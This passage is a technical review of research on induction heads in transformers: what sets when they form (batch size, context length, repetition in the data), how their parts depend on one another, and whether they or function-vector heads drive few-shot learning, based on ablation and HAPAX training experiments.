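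| 1,024 | 2,048 | 2.1 million | about 390 | about 0.8 billion |

The second model needs far fewer steps to form induction heads but about 39 times as many tokens, so neither number is fixed across training runs. According to the formula, doubling the batch size reduces steps by 23% and raises tokens by 55%. A larger batch gives a more accurate gradient, so each step makes more progress, but progress per step grows more slowly than the batch size.

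### How good the fit is

The predicted and observed numbers of tokens have a correlation of 0.986. This overstates the formula's accuracy, because the number of tokens is the number of steps multiplied by B × C, and B × C alone varied by a factor of about 4,000. Even a poor estimate of the steps would therefore give a high correlation. In a harder test, Aoyama and colleagues repeatedly left out a fifth of the models, fitted the formula to the rest and predicted the steps for those left out. The formula explained between 77% and 93% of the variation in steps, which is still a good result given that it uses only two numbers, both known before training starts.

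Model size had no significant effect on when induction heads formed between 50 million and 7 billion weights, but the 95% interval is wide enough that a tenfold larger model could form them in anywhere from 26% fewer steps to 33% more. All the models above 350 million weights came from Pythia and had the same batch and context size, so nobody has checked whether the exponents hold for large models. The largest size is 140 times the smallest, although the paper describes the range as more than three orders of magnitude.

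The formula may also fail for large batches. With a context of 1,024 tokens, increasing the batch from 128 to 512 sequences cut the average number of steps to formation by about 16% over three seeds, whereas the formula predicts 40%. Aoyama and colleagues suspect that beyond some batch size, further sequences hardly improve the gradient. The number of steps would then stop falling, the number of tokens would rise in proportion to the batch, and the formula would predict formation too early. The formula has no terms for learning rate or vocabulary size because both were the same in all the models they trained on web text, but they expect vocabulary size to matter.

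### Enough repetition to learn from

Models with contexts of 4, 8 or 16 tokens never formed induction heads. Their heads attended to the right token no more than expected by chance. This is probably because more than 95% of such short sequences contained no repeated pair of tokens, so an induction head would rarely have been useful.

To separate the effect of repetition from that of context size, Aoyama and colleagues kept the context size fixed and varied the share of sequences that contained a repeated pair. When only 30% did, no induction heads formed. With more repetition, the prefix-matching score climbed faster and ended higher. Repetition had no significant effect on when the climb began, but the test included only a few runs, and the correlation pointed towards an earlier start.

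They then measured repetition more finely, with two quantities:

- **Frequency** is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the sequence.
- **Reliability** is the share of those repeated tokens that are followed by the same token as before.

In "Ada Stone sang and Ada Stone wept", two of the seven words are repeats, so the frequency is 2/7. The second "Ada" is again followed by "Stone", but the second "Stone" is followed by "wept" instead of "sang", so the reliability is 1/2.

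Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 models on artificial text that kept the word-pair statistics of web text but had different values of the two quantities. A fairly clear boundary separated the models that formed induction heads from those that didn't:

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

For induction heads to form when half the tokens are repeats, about 20% of those repeats must be followed by the same token as before. If only a tenth are repeats, about 37% must be. Reliability matters more than frequency, which makes sense because a repeated token that is followed by something new each time trains a model not to copy. The exact numbers don't carry over to ordinary text, since the researchers controlled repetition only in the second half of each sequence.

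Repetition was necessary in these experiments but not sufficient. In fully synthetic data where each word was independent of the one before, no head passed the prefix-matching test, even when frequency and reliability were both 0.9. These models did show some induction-like behaviour on other measures. Near the boundary, at a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, heads formed only in data that had both word categories and a Zipfian distribution, in which a few words are very common and most are rare, as in natural language.

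These results extend earlier work on images. As Aoyama and colleagues summarise it, Chan and colleagues (2022) trained transformers to label an image after seeing several image-label pairs. The models learned more from context and relied less on labels stored in their weights when the data were "bursty" (the same kinds of item appeared in clusters), when items varied within each class, and when labels changed. Only a Zipfian distribution produced models that were good at both learning from context and using stored labels. A bursty sequence is more likely to contain the label the model must predict at the end, which raises both frequency and reliability.

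### Three parts that need one another

Enough repetition in the training data makes an induction head useful, but doesn't explain why the head forms late and abruptly. Nanda and Lieberum had suggested that a previous-token head and an induction head can't reduce the loss without each other. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) tested which parts of the circuit depend on each other by controlling some of them during training.

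The models were two-layer attention-only transformers. They were given two handwritten characters, each with a label, followed by a third character from the same class as one of the first two, and had to output the third character's label. The labels were assigned at random in each sequence, so storing them in the weights did not help. Accuracy first levelled off at about 50%, when the model was choosing between the two labels in the context no better than chance. It then rose to 99.99% as induction heads formed.

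In a method they call clamping, the researchers fixed part of the computation at its correct form from the start of training and let the network learn the rest. They identified three parts:

| Fixed from the start | Left to learn | Course of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | all three parts | long plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 iterations |
| copying the previous token | matching; copying the label to the output | plateau, then a drop over about 75,000 |
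| copying the label to the output | copying the previous token; matching | short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 |
| copying the previous token; matching | copying the label to the output | smooth decline |
| copying the previous token; copying the label to the output | matching | nearly smooth decline |

A part that learned alone improved steadily. The loss plateaued and then dropped suddenly only when two or more parts had to develop together. The result for copying the label to the output was surprising, because most earlier work had treated that step as easy and focused on how the head finds the right token.

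A small calculation shows why such parts hold each other back. Suppose the output is the product of three numbers, a × b × c, the target is 1, and the loss is ½(1 − abc)². The strength of the push on a is then

(1 − abc) × b × c

If a, b and c all start at 0.1, the growth rate of a is about 0.01. If b and c are already 1 and a is still 0.1, the rate is 0.9, or 90 times as high. Each number grows slowly while the other two are small, and as they grow, they speed each other up. Singh and colleagues used a version of this model with vectors and found the same plateau and drop.

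Splitting the circuit into parts also explained why different data cause different delays. More classes of character slowed the learning of matching but not copying, and more labels slowed the learning of copying but not matching. Both changes delayed the full circuit, so the delay alone would not have shown which part was responsible. Singh and colleagues suggest that large vocabularies might delay induction heads in language models by making copying harder, but they did not test this.

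Induction heads formed faster when the model had spare heads. When the researchers disabled all but one of the eight second-layer heads throughout training, the model still learned the task whichever head they kept, but it took somewhat longer. This is compatible with Aoyama and colleagues' result on model size, because even their smallest model had eight heads per layer, and additional heads may stop helping once there are enough.

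### Why a longer context can speed up or delay formation

In Aoyama and colleagues' experiments, models with longer contexts formed induction heads in fewer training steps. This appears to contradict a proof in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) that formation time in a simplified transformer grows with the square of the context length.

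Their task gives the model N pairs of an item and a label, then repeats one item and asks for its label. They first proved that, however many weights the model has, training moves them along only 19 directions. In experiments, just three of these mattered for the induction head, and the head formed in much the same way, or slightly faster, when the researchers removed the other sixteen. An earlier model by Reddy had described an induction head with three corresponding parameters. Muşat and colleagues worked out how gradient descent would learn them:

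1. At first, each head attends evenly to everything before it. The correct label makes up only about 1/N of what the head retrieves, but this is better than nothing, and the output layer learns to use it. This takes a time proportional to N.
2. The second layer then learns to match the repeated item with its earlier occurrence. The first layer attaches items to their labels only weakly, by a factor of about 1/N, so the learning signal shrinks again, to about 1/N². This stage takes a time proportional to N².
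3. With the other two parts in place, the first layer gets a strong signal and soon learns to attend to the item just before each label.

For long contexts, doubling the number of pairs therefore roughly quadruples the total time. The proof assumes that all weights start at zero, that only the three important quantities can change, that the inputs have no similarity to one another, and that the question is always about the last pair. Training runs of the simplified model matched the predicted quadratic growth, but the exponent may differ in a full language model.

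The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because lengthening the context has different effects in the two experiments. In Muşat and colleagues' task, each sequence contains one question with one useful pair, so a longer context adds only distracting pairs. In ordinary text, the model makes a prediction at every position, so a longer context adds more predictions and more repeated words to learn from. Aoyama and colleagues use this distinction to explain why Zucchet and colleagues (2025) found later formation with longer contexts in a recall task. In Aoyama and colleagues' own experiments, the additional text and repetition probably outweighed the difficulty of searching a longer context.

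Muşat and colleagues also suggest that bursty data might help by shortening the effective context, because items of the same class are closer together. They have not tested this idea, which would link their theory to Chan and colleagues' experiments.

### What models do before the heads form

In several of these experiments, models learned to use the context before they learned to search it. Singh and colleagues' model picked between the two labels it had seen, and Muşat and colleagues' model averaged over all the pairs. Edelman and colleagues (2024) found a similar stage with Markov chains, sequences in which each symbol depends only on the one before. They kept changing the rule that generated the sequences, so the model had to infer it from the context.

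*Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) describes three stages in Edelman and colleagues' results. The models first ignored the context, then predicted the symbols most common in it, and finally predicted the symbols that had tended to follow the current one. Only the last stage requires induction heads, so at least on simple tasks, models can start using context to improve their predictions before these heads exist.

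Lavie and colleagues mathematically studied one part of the circuit, the copying of the previous token. Networks with ordinary attention switched abruptly from averaging over the whole context to copying when the training set reached about 300 sequences. Those with linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, began to average early and then moved gradually towards copying. These results compare networks trained on different amounts of data, not stages of a single training run, but they suggest that the abruptness depends partly on the form of attention.

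### Heads that weigh partial matches

The data also affect which kind of induction head forms. In *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on Markov chains in which the next token depends on the last k tokens. When k is large, exact repeats of the last k tokens are rare, so a head that used only those repeats would often have little or no evidence for predicting the next token.

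They showed that the same two-layer circuit can use partial matches too. It gives each earlier position a weight of

e^(sum of β over the matching tokens)

where β sets how much a match at each place counts. Suppose k is 2 and β is 2 for both places. An exact match then gets a weight of e⁴, or about 55, and a match on one token gets e², or about 7.4. If the only exact match was followed by "red" and four partial matches were followed by "blue", the head favours "red" by about 65% to 35%. With β at 1, it favours "blue" by about 60% to 40%. As β grows, the head approaches the textbook case, in which only exact matches count.

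If the sequence starts with a special token, the head can also attend to that token to add a fixed amount of probability to every possible next token, which avoids overconfident predictions when evidence is scarce. The trained models used whichever of these methods suited the task, and models with a start token combined both when related contexts had similar continuations. Partial matching may also account for some of the benefit that Redwood Research could not explain with exact matches alone, although D'Angelo and colleagues studied artificial sequences, while Redwood studied a model trained on text.

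### Which training examples matter

The phase change is abrupt, so particular pieces of training text might set it off. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, looked for such text in Pythia models with 14 to 160 million weights. For each sample of text, they compared the direction in which it pushed an induction head's weights with the direction that would strengthen the head's induction behaviour, correcting for how sensitive the loss is to each direction. They rated a sample as more influential the more closely the two directions agreed.

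These scores are estimates, so Chen and colleagues checked them by retraining. When they ignored the most influential samples, at most 10% of the total, induction heads formed later or more weakly. When they repeated those samples, the heads formed sooner. Ignoring or repeating random samples made little difference. The influential samples were highly repetitive. Many were XML or LaTeX code, and some were meaningless strings of the same few letters.

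This fits well with Aoyama and colleagues' results on repetition and adds evidence from real training text. Chen and colleagues also had a language model describe the patterns in the influential samples and write programs to generate similar text. Adding this synthetic text raised induction-head scores by 10–16% at the end of the training interval in all four model sizes. This increase is compatible with Aoyama and colleagues' finding that repetition mainly affects how fast the score climbs, since a higher score at a fixed point doesn't show that the climb began earlier.

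The top 10% of samples accounted for up to half of the total influence, but they were spread evenly over the analysed stretch of training. Samples from before, during and after the transition worked about equally well when Chen and colleagues inserted them at the same point. The heads also kept developing with a random 95% of the samples left out. This roughly fits the formula, under which cutting the batch size to a twentieth should only triple the number of steps.

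The influential samples were spread evenly, so an unusual batch of text is unlikely to have triggered the transition. Chen and colleagues conclude that induction heads build up steadily as the model trains on more text, and that repetitive samples speed this up. However, they computed influence only for a window around the transition, so the even spread does not show that text from much earlier or later would be equally useful. Developers also normally shuffle training text, which would spread any kind of sample evenly.

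Their results also show how much a formation point depends on its definition. In one experiment, they placed the transition at steps 1,400 to 1,500, or about 3 billion tokens, but the formula gives about 0.8 billion for Pythia's batch and context size. Part of the gap probably arises because the formula marks the point where the score first begins to climb. The model may also have been smaller than any Pythia model used to fit the formula.

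### In-context learning that fades

A model that forms an induction head may later stop using it. Singh and others reported in 2023 that in some synthetic settings, in-context learning appeared and then disappeared as training continued. In a 2024 study motivated by this result, they describe the disappearance as a possible outcome when a task has several competing solutions. For example, a model that sees the same image with the same label throughout training can either read the label from the context or store it in its weights, and it may learn the first solution before the second.

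The 2024 experiments could not show this fading, because the labels were random and the model had no fixed answers to store. Singh and colleagues therefore leave its cause to future work. Language models are probably somewhere in between. They can store common phrases, but new documents contain names and facts that the models could not have learned from earlier text, so copying from the context remains useful. Olsson and colleagues' token-loss difference shows no sign of fading in ordinary pretraining, although they warned that the mechanism could change while the score stayed steady. Fading may be more likely in fine-tuning with many passes over a small dataset.

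### Experiments that would separate the causes

Training settings and data affect when induction heads form, but most experiments on natural text changed several of them at once. Researchers could separate their effects by training one model on batches of 128 sequences of 256 tokens and another on batches of 16 sequences of 2,048 tokens, so that both process 32,768 tokens per step. The formula predicts that the model with the longer context would form its heads in about 40% fewer steps. Researchers could then repeat the comparison with text in which repetition is equally frequent and reliable for both models. If the advantage disappeared, repetition was probably the cause. If the longer context instead delayed the heads, the harder search that Muşat and colleagues describe would matter in natural language too.

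The formula needs a similar test on large models. Researchers would train models of several billion weights at three or four combinations of batch and context size, including very large batches. Before training, they would define the formation point and publish the formula's predictions. They would also need to save checkpoints often around the predicted step and use more than one seed. If the predictions held, the formation point would depend on batch and context size in much the same way at every scale tested. If they failed only for large batches, the formula would need a limit on how much a bigger batch can help. If they failed for large models at ordinary batch sizes, the claim that model size doesn't matter would have to be restricted to small models.

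Researchers could test whether induction heads fade in language models by training one model for many passes over a fixed set of documents and another on new documents for the same number of steps. They would track prefix-matching scores in both models and regularly disable the heads to see whether predictions still depended on them. A decline only in the first model would suggest that induction heads lose their role when the weights can store the answers.

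## Whether induction heads drive few-shot learning in larger models

People who credit induction heads with in-context learning usually mean few-shot learning, but Olsson and colleagues disabled heads only in small models and measured the token-loss difference. Other researchers have since disabled induction heads in models of up to 20 billion weights and measured few-shot accuracy directly. The first results supported the popular claim, but in a comparison with better controls, most of the effect came from a different kind of head.

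### The first ablations in large models

Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied OPT-66B, a language model with 66 billion weights. They could remove up to 70% of its attention heads with little loss of accuracy on a range of tasks, according to *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (Crosbie and Shutova, 2024). Mostly the same heads mattered for every task, and some of them had high prefix-matching scores. The important heads therefore overlapped with the induction heads, but Bansal and colleagues did not test the effect of removing the induction heads.

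Crosbie and Shutova removed the 1% or 3% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, replacing each head's output with its average. In Llama, that is about 10 or 31 of 1,024 heads. For comparison, they removed the same number of random heads from the same layers.

Their main tasks used made-up labels, so the models had to learn the meaning of each label from the prompt. In one task, "Foo" marked letter sequences that repeat a pair, such as X H X H, and "Bar" marked random sequences. In another, "Foo" marked a fruit followed by an animal, and "Bar" a piece of furniture followed by a profession. Guessing gives about 50%. With ten examples, accuracy was as follows:

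| Task | Model | No heads removed | 1% induction | 1% random | 3% induction | 3% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated letters | Llama-3-8B | 91.3% | 59.7% | 85.9% | 51.5% | 79.7% |
| Repeated letters | InternLM2-20B | 88.1% | 73.4% | 86.9% | 72.5% | 84.1% |
| Word pairs | Llama-3-8B | 99.4% | 96.2% | 99.3% | 69.4% | 98.3% |
| Word pairs | InternLM2-20B | 95.6% | 90.0% | 94.6% | 89.1% | 96.3% |

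Removing about ten induction heads lowered Llama's score on repeated letters by more than 30 points, while removing random heads lowered it by about five. On ordinary language tasks, the researchers measured how much ten examples improved accuracy over none. When the task was to classify sentences as subjective or objective, removing the 1% of heads with the highest induction scores reduced this improvement by 63.8%, compared with 11.8% for random heads. Hate speech detection was an exception and showed no such difference.

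They also left the heads in place but stopped them from attending to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier. In Llama, this did nearly as much damage as removing the heads. In InternLM2 it did more, and with 3% of heads affected, accuracy on repeated letters fell to 61.2%, compared with 72.5% when the heads were removed. The heads' attention to these positions therefore matters, but in the letter tasks the blocked positions included the labels of all earlier examples, and a head that works out the task in some other way would probably need to read those labels too.

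The choice of tasks may also have favoured induction heads. The examples were balanced between the labels, so the right answer always appeared in the prompt, and the model could succeed by finding a similar example and copying its label. The result may not extend to tasks whose answer is missing from the prompt, such as naming Kenya's capital after seeing those of France and Japan. Crosbie and Shutova note that their experiments cannot show whether other mechanisms also contribute.

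### Heads that represent the task

Todd and colleagues (2024) and Hendel and colleagues (2023) independently proposed such a mechanism. They found that a model summarises the task in a prompt as a vector, now usually called a function vector. If researchers add the vector for "name the capital" to the model's internal state, the model tends to name capitals even when the prompt contains no useful examples. The attention heads that produce these vectors are called function-vector heads.

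Yin and Steinhardt used Todd and colleagues' method to identify them. For each head and task, it works as follows:

1. Run the model on many prompts that demonstrate the task correctly, and average the head's output over them.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that a prompt might read "France: Cairo", "Japan: Paris", "Egypt: Tokyo", "Kenya:". The examples no longer show what the task is.
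3. Run the model on the shuffled prompt, once as it is and once with the head's output replaced by the average from the first step.
4. Calculate the head's function-vector score:

score = probability of the right answer with the replacement − probability without it

If the replacement raises the probability of "Nairobi" from 0.10 to 0.25, the head scores 0.15 on that prompt. The researchers averaged the scores over many prompts and tasks and counted the top 2% of heads as function-vector heads. As a check, they added up the average outputs of these heads and inserted the sum a third of the way through the model. This restored most of the accuracy lost to shuffling in most models, but it failed in the 2.8-billion-weight Pythia model.

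A prefix-matching score measures where a head attends in a string of random tokens, whereas a function-vector score measures how much the head improves answers on few-shot tasks. Heads with high function-vector scores therefore have a built-in advantage when heads are compared on few-shot accuracy. Yin and Steinhardt reduced this advantage by using 26 of their 45 tasks to score and select the heads and the other 19 to measure accuracy.

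### Why exclusion changes the answer

They compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. Seven models were from the Pythia family, four from GPT-2 and one from Llama 2. In seven of the 12 models, the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score had no heads in common. In the other five, 5–15% of the heads were on both lists.

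But the scores were still related. In most models, the typical function-vector head ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. Removing the top 10% of heads by induction score therefore also removes many function-vector heads, and an experimenter may wrongly attribute the effect of losing them to the loss of induction heads.

Ablation with exclusion removes heads of one type while keeping the top 2% of the other type. In a model with 1,024 heads, 2% is about 20 heads. To remove 100 induction heads, the experimenter ranks the heads by induction score, skips any of the 20 strongest function-vector heads, and removes the first 100 that remain. To remove function-vector heads, the experimenter ranks the heads by function-vector score and skips the 20 strongest induction heads.

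Without exclusion, removing induction heads hurt few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads did, as in Crosbie and Shutova's experiments. Removing function-vector heads hurt it even more, though the two effects converged as more heads were removed. With exclusion, removing induction heads did about as little harm as removing random heads in models with more than a billion weights. Removing function-vector heads was still very damaging, and the gap between the effects of removing the two kinds of head widened with model size. In the 70-million-weight model, removing either kind had a similar effect.

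Excluding heads that do both kinds of work biases the test against induction. Removing only the other induction heads leaves these in place, so any contribution induction makes through them is not counted. But the opposite test, which removed function-vector heads, also left the strongest induction heads in place, and few-shot accuracy still fell sharply. This difference between the two results is the best evidence that function-vector heads matter more, though it doesn't rule out a contribution from induction in heads that do both.

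Overlap probably does not fully explain the earlier result either. When the two top-2% lists share no heads, exclusion makes no difference until the experimenter removes more than 2% of heads. Crosbie and Shutova saw a drop of more than 30 points after removing 1%. Their models may have had more overlap than most of the 12 models, or their tasks may have depended more on copying a label from the prompt.

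### Why the two measures disagree

Yin and Steinhardt attribute most of the disagreement with Olsson and colleagues to the choice of measure. They repeated the ablations with exclusion but measured the token-loss difference, and the ranking reversed in models above 345 million weights. Removing induction heads now reduced the difference more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap shrank as models grew. In the smallest models, removing either kind of head had little more effect than removing random heads, which is surprising given how strongly induction heads affected this measure in Olsson and colleagues' small models.

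Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, found the same reversal in three models based on a 3-billion-weight design. Their measurements at each position in a text also suggest why it happens. When they removed 9% of the heads, the damage from losing function-vector heads levelled off early in the text, but the damage from losing induction heads kept growing with position, as one would expect if a longer text offers more to copy.

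The token-loss difference compares the loss at two positions, so it doesn't reflect damage that affects both equally. Suppose a model has a loss of 3.0 nats at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th, a difference of 0.4. An ablation that adds 0.3 nats at both positions leaves the difference unchanged. An ablation that adds 0.1 at the 50th token and 0.3 at the 500th reduces the difference to 0.2, despite doing less harm overall. In the standard 3-billion-weight model, function-vector heads mattered more than induction heads for predicting text beyond the first few tokens, although removing them reduced the token-loss difference less.

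### Heads that change their role

Yin and Steinhardt also followed individual heads through training, using eight checkpoints from each Pythia model. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many of the eventual function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. The researchers found no head that changed in the other direction.

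One possible explanation is that a head that already finds relevant earlier examples is a good starting point for one that works out what the examples have in common. Few-shot accuracy also began to rise at about the time the induction heads appeared, long before the function-vector heads did, so induction may support the early stage of few-shot learning even if it matters less later.

However, some function-vector heads never had high induction scores, so not all of them began as induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt also considered the possibility that the heads never switch. They might combine induction with another mechanism throughout, and their induction scores would then fall only because their attention becomes more varied. But removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still greatly harmed few-shot learning, which is evidence against this explanation.

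Checkpoints alone cannot show whether induction is a necessary stage. To find out, researchers have to interfere with training.

### Training that does not reward copying

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, attempted this with a method called HAPAX, after *hapax legomenon*, a word that occurs only once in a text. The model reads ordinary text, but training ignores its loss on any token that an induction head could have predicted, meaning any token that completes a pair already seen in the same context.

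In "Ada Stone sang and Ada Stone wept", training ignores the second "Stone" because "Ada Stone" has occurred before. It counts the second "Ada" because "and Ada" is new, and it counts "wept" because "Stone wept" is new. An induction head would predict "sang" instead of "wept", which would increase the loss. When a token has occurred before, the next prediction counts only if the next token has not followed it before, so HAPAX removes the reward for copying and also trains the model not to copy.

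The researchers trained an ordinary model and a HAPAX model, each with a billion weights, on the same 41.7 billion tokens. For HAPAX, they excluded the loss on 31.7% of the tokens. At the end of training, HAPAX was 66% less accurate than the ordinary model at repeating a string of random tokens. To check whether this was because HAPAX had fewer tokens to learn from, they trained a third model, excluding the loss on the same number of tokens, chosen at random. After 5,000 steps, the third model repeated random strings with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for HAPAX.

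Then they gave the models 34 few-shot tasks that call for an answer other than a word copied from the query, such as translating a word or naming a capital. Each prompt contained five examples. In some of these tasks there are only a few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples by chance. The researchers therefore also ran a version that kept it out:

| Tasks | Ordinary model | HAPAX | Ordinary model, answer kept out | HAPAX, answer kept out |
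|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 34 | 20.6% | 19.5% | 15.1% | 22.1% |
| Changing or counting letters (8) | 28.6% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 31.7% |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3% | 39.8% | 30.3% | 39.9% |
| Knowledge of the world (11) | 18.1% | 18.8% | 12.4% | 21.4% |
| Translation into English (8) | 4.3% | 6.1% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| Sentence-level tasks (3) | 39.2% | 9.4% | 4.7% | 18.1% |

HAPAX nearly matched the ordinary model's average accuracy on the standard test and did better when the answer did not appear in the prompt. Both models also developed the ability at about the same point in training. Strong copying is therefore not necessary for this kind of few-shot learning, at least in models of this size.

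### Neither test is neutral

These results don't show that HAPAX models are better few-shot learners. The ordinary model tends to repeat answers it has seen, while the HAPAX model tends to avoid them. Repetition helps on the standard test whenever the right answer is among the examples. When the researchers exclude the right answer from the examples, every repeated answer is wrong, which favors the HAPAX model.

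In the standard test of judging a sentence's sentiment, the ordinary model scored 64.6% and HAPAX 17.4%. When the right label was kept out of the examples, the ordinary model fell to 2.7% and HAPAX rose to 36.8%. The models' ability to recognise sentiment can hardly have changed that much between the two tests, so much of the change must come from their tendency to repeat a label.

Translation and word-form tasks offer a fairer comparison, because their answers rarely recur and excluding those that do makes almost no difference. HAPAX did better on both, but even there, part of its lead may come from avoiding mistaken copies rather than from learning the task better.

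In the HAPAX model, few-shot accuracy improved over training while the token-loss difference worsened, which is evidence that the two measures can move in opposite directions. In the ordinary model, the token-loss difference rose suddenly early in training, as Olsson and colleagues had observed. When Şahin and colleagues measured the difference only at positions where copying could not predict the token, the ordinary model no longer showed a sudden rise, and the HAPAX model did at least as well. The early rise therefore mostly reflects copying.

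### How much induction remained

HAPAX weakened the induction heads but did not eliminate them. In the ordinary model, 12 of 128 heads at some point reached a prefix-matching score above 80%, compared with one in the HAPAX model. The HAPAX model also partly recovered its ability to copy. It was about 86% less accurate than the ordinary model at repeating random strings after 5,000 steps, but 66% less accurate by the end of training. A weaker form of induction could therefore still have helped few-shot learning develop.

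Şahin and colleagues tried harsher methods, but these were less informative. A stricter version of HAPAX also ignored tokens that completed a merely similar pair, such as the same word with and without a space in front. It reduced copying of random strings by 89%, but ignored 52.5% of all tokens. Average few-shot accuracy fell to 10.9% in the standard test and 12.8% with the answer kept out. The extra loss of accuracy might mean that few-shot learning needs some induction, or that the model had too little left to learn from.

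Penalising the attention pattern directly did not stop the models from copying. They stopped attending to the usual position but learned to copy by reading from the position next to it. A low prefix-matching score therefore does not guarantee that a model has stopped copying, which matters for any attempt to remove induction. In a smaller model, resetting every head that became a strong induction head also failed, and produced about three times as many of them.

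One result suggests that the ordinary model relied on part of the induction circuit for few-shot learning. Removing its top two previous-token heads reduced few-shot accuracy almost to zero, while the HAPAX model was less sensitive. Previous-token heads have other uses, such as combining the pieces of a long word, so this does not prove that the ordinary model needed induction. But models with similar scores may reach their answers in different ways, so the HAPAX model's success without much copying does not show that the ordinary model could do without it.

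The main results also come from one random seed per condition. Two further seeds, run on different hardware and with a different number format, showed similar patterns. Results were also similar for a pair of models with 2.8 billion weights, where HAPAX scored 25.2% and the ordinary model 23.0%, or 30.3% and 18.4% with the answer kept out. Accuracy was low throughout, and the billion-weight models got only about 2% right on translation from Polish. The main runs stopped at step 19,900, soon after function-vector heads appear in Pythia models trained with the same settings, so the experiment covers mainly the early development of few-shot learning. Function-vector heads did form in the HAPAX model, however, and removing them reduced accuracy.

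### What induction heads are good for

The evidence that induction heads drive few-shot learning is much stronger for tasks whose answer appears in the prompt. Şahin and colleagues also tested such tasks, and HAPAX did worse than the ordinary model on all but one of those that showed a clear difference. It scored 19.1% at choosing the first of three words, compared with 94.9% for the ordinary model, and 19.9% at finding a person's name in a sentence, compared with 72.0%.

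Removing induction heads from trained models has similar effects. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, without these heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted artificial token sequences no better than chance. A 3-billion-parameter model got much worse but stayed above chance, so it probably had some other way to use the context. Removing the same number of other heads did little harm.

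Induction heads also help models recall things in order. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, gave models with 7 to 9 billion weights a list of 500 common words in random order, followed by a repeat of one word from the middle. Most of the models slightly favoured the word that had come next in the list. In the chat version of Mistral, the next word had a probability of 4.3% with one induction head removed and 1.4% with 100 removed. In the chat version of Qwen, it fell from 0.42% to 0.02%, which is below the 0.2% each word would get from an even spread over the list, so the preference had disappeared. Removing random heads usually strengthened the preference.

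The researchers then gave Llama and Qwen examples of a copying task and asked them to repeat lists of 14 letters. Removing induction heads again hurt performance more than removing random heads. This is few-shot learning, but the models only had to copy, so the result is little evidence of how much induction heads matter when the answer can't be copied from the prompt.

The evidence from speech is harder to classify. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (Pouw, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) studied SpiritLM, a version of Llama 2 7B further trained on speech. The model received an example sentence as both text and speech, then had to generate speech for a new written sentence. Removing the 50 heads with the highest prefix-matching scores on speech caused a large drop in performance, while removing random heads caused a small one. The two sentences shared no words, so the model could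 not succeed by copying whole words. It might still have reused short sounds, since each speech token covers only 25 milliseconds.

However, Pouw and colleagues did not exclude function-vector heads. The 50 heads make up about 5% of the model's heads, and many function-vector heads in other models rank near the top 5% for induction. Some of the drop may therefore come from function-vector heads, which represent the task.

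### Induction heads are not all alike

Induction heads are quite varied, although these studies treat them as a group. In SpiritLM, 25 of the 50 strongest heads for speech were also among the 50 strongest for text. Removing only the 25 speech-specific heads did about as much damage as removing all 50, while removing the 25 text-specific heads did less.

Heads can also find the matching token without promoting it. In the HAPAX model, six of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores made the matching token less likely, as did two of the top ten in the ordinary model. Olsson and colleagues required an induction head both to match and to copy, but most later ablations selected heads by matching alone. Removing heads that promote the matching token together with heads that suppress it may make induction look less important than it is.

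Induction scores are hard to compare across studies. Bajaj and colleagues report an average score of 0.34 for the heads of Llama-3.1-8B, with averages for other models from 0.26 in Qwen to 0.54 in Mistral. Crosbie and Shutova found that only about 3% of the heads in the closely related Llama-3-8B scored 0.3 or more. Bajaj and colleagues repeated a list of 1,000 common words once, while Crosbie and Shutova used 50 random tokens repeated several times, but it is unclear whether this explains such a large gap. Until someone explains it, researchers should not use a cutoff from one study to define induction heads in another.

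### Designs that rely on them more

The importance of induction heads also depends on how developers build a model. Kapl and colleagues compared a standard 36-layer model with two alternatives trained on the same 100 billion tokens. One started with four layers and grew to 36 by repeatedly duplicating a block of layers. The copies then trained separately. The other had 28 different layers and ran eight of them twice.

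Function-vector heads still mattered more for few-shot performance in all three models. But when the researchers removed a large share of the induction heads with exclusion, few-shot performance fell further in the grown and looped models than in the standard one. In these two models, induction heads also mattered more than function-vector heads for predicting tokens late in a text.

Growing the model copied useful early heads into later layers, which helps to explain this. The grown model's 12 strongest induction heads descended from only four heads in the original four-layer model, and ten of them came from two. The grown model also outscored the standard one on school mathematics problems, by about seven percentage points when given eight examples. However, the ablations used other tasks, so they do not show that induction heads produced this gain.

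Given this result, Yin and Steinhardt's finding that induction heads have a small effect on few-shot accuracy may hold for standard transformers but not equally for other designs. It is also unclear whether the finding holds for models with more than 7 billion weights, the size of the largest model tested with exclusion. The 20-billion-weight ablation did not include that control.

### Separating shared heads and stages of training

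A better ablation would sort heads into three groups, those that score high only for induction, only for function vectors, or for both, and remove the same number from each. It would select induction heads by copying as well as matching, and test the model on tasks with the answer in the prompt and tasks without it. If removing the induction-only heads hurt performance only when the answer was in the prompt, most of the existing results would be consistent with each other. If it hurt performance on both types of task in large models, Yin and Steinhardt's conclusion would need revising. OPT-66B would be a good place to start, since Bansal and colleagues have already ranked its heads by importance.

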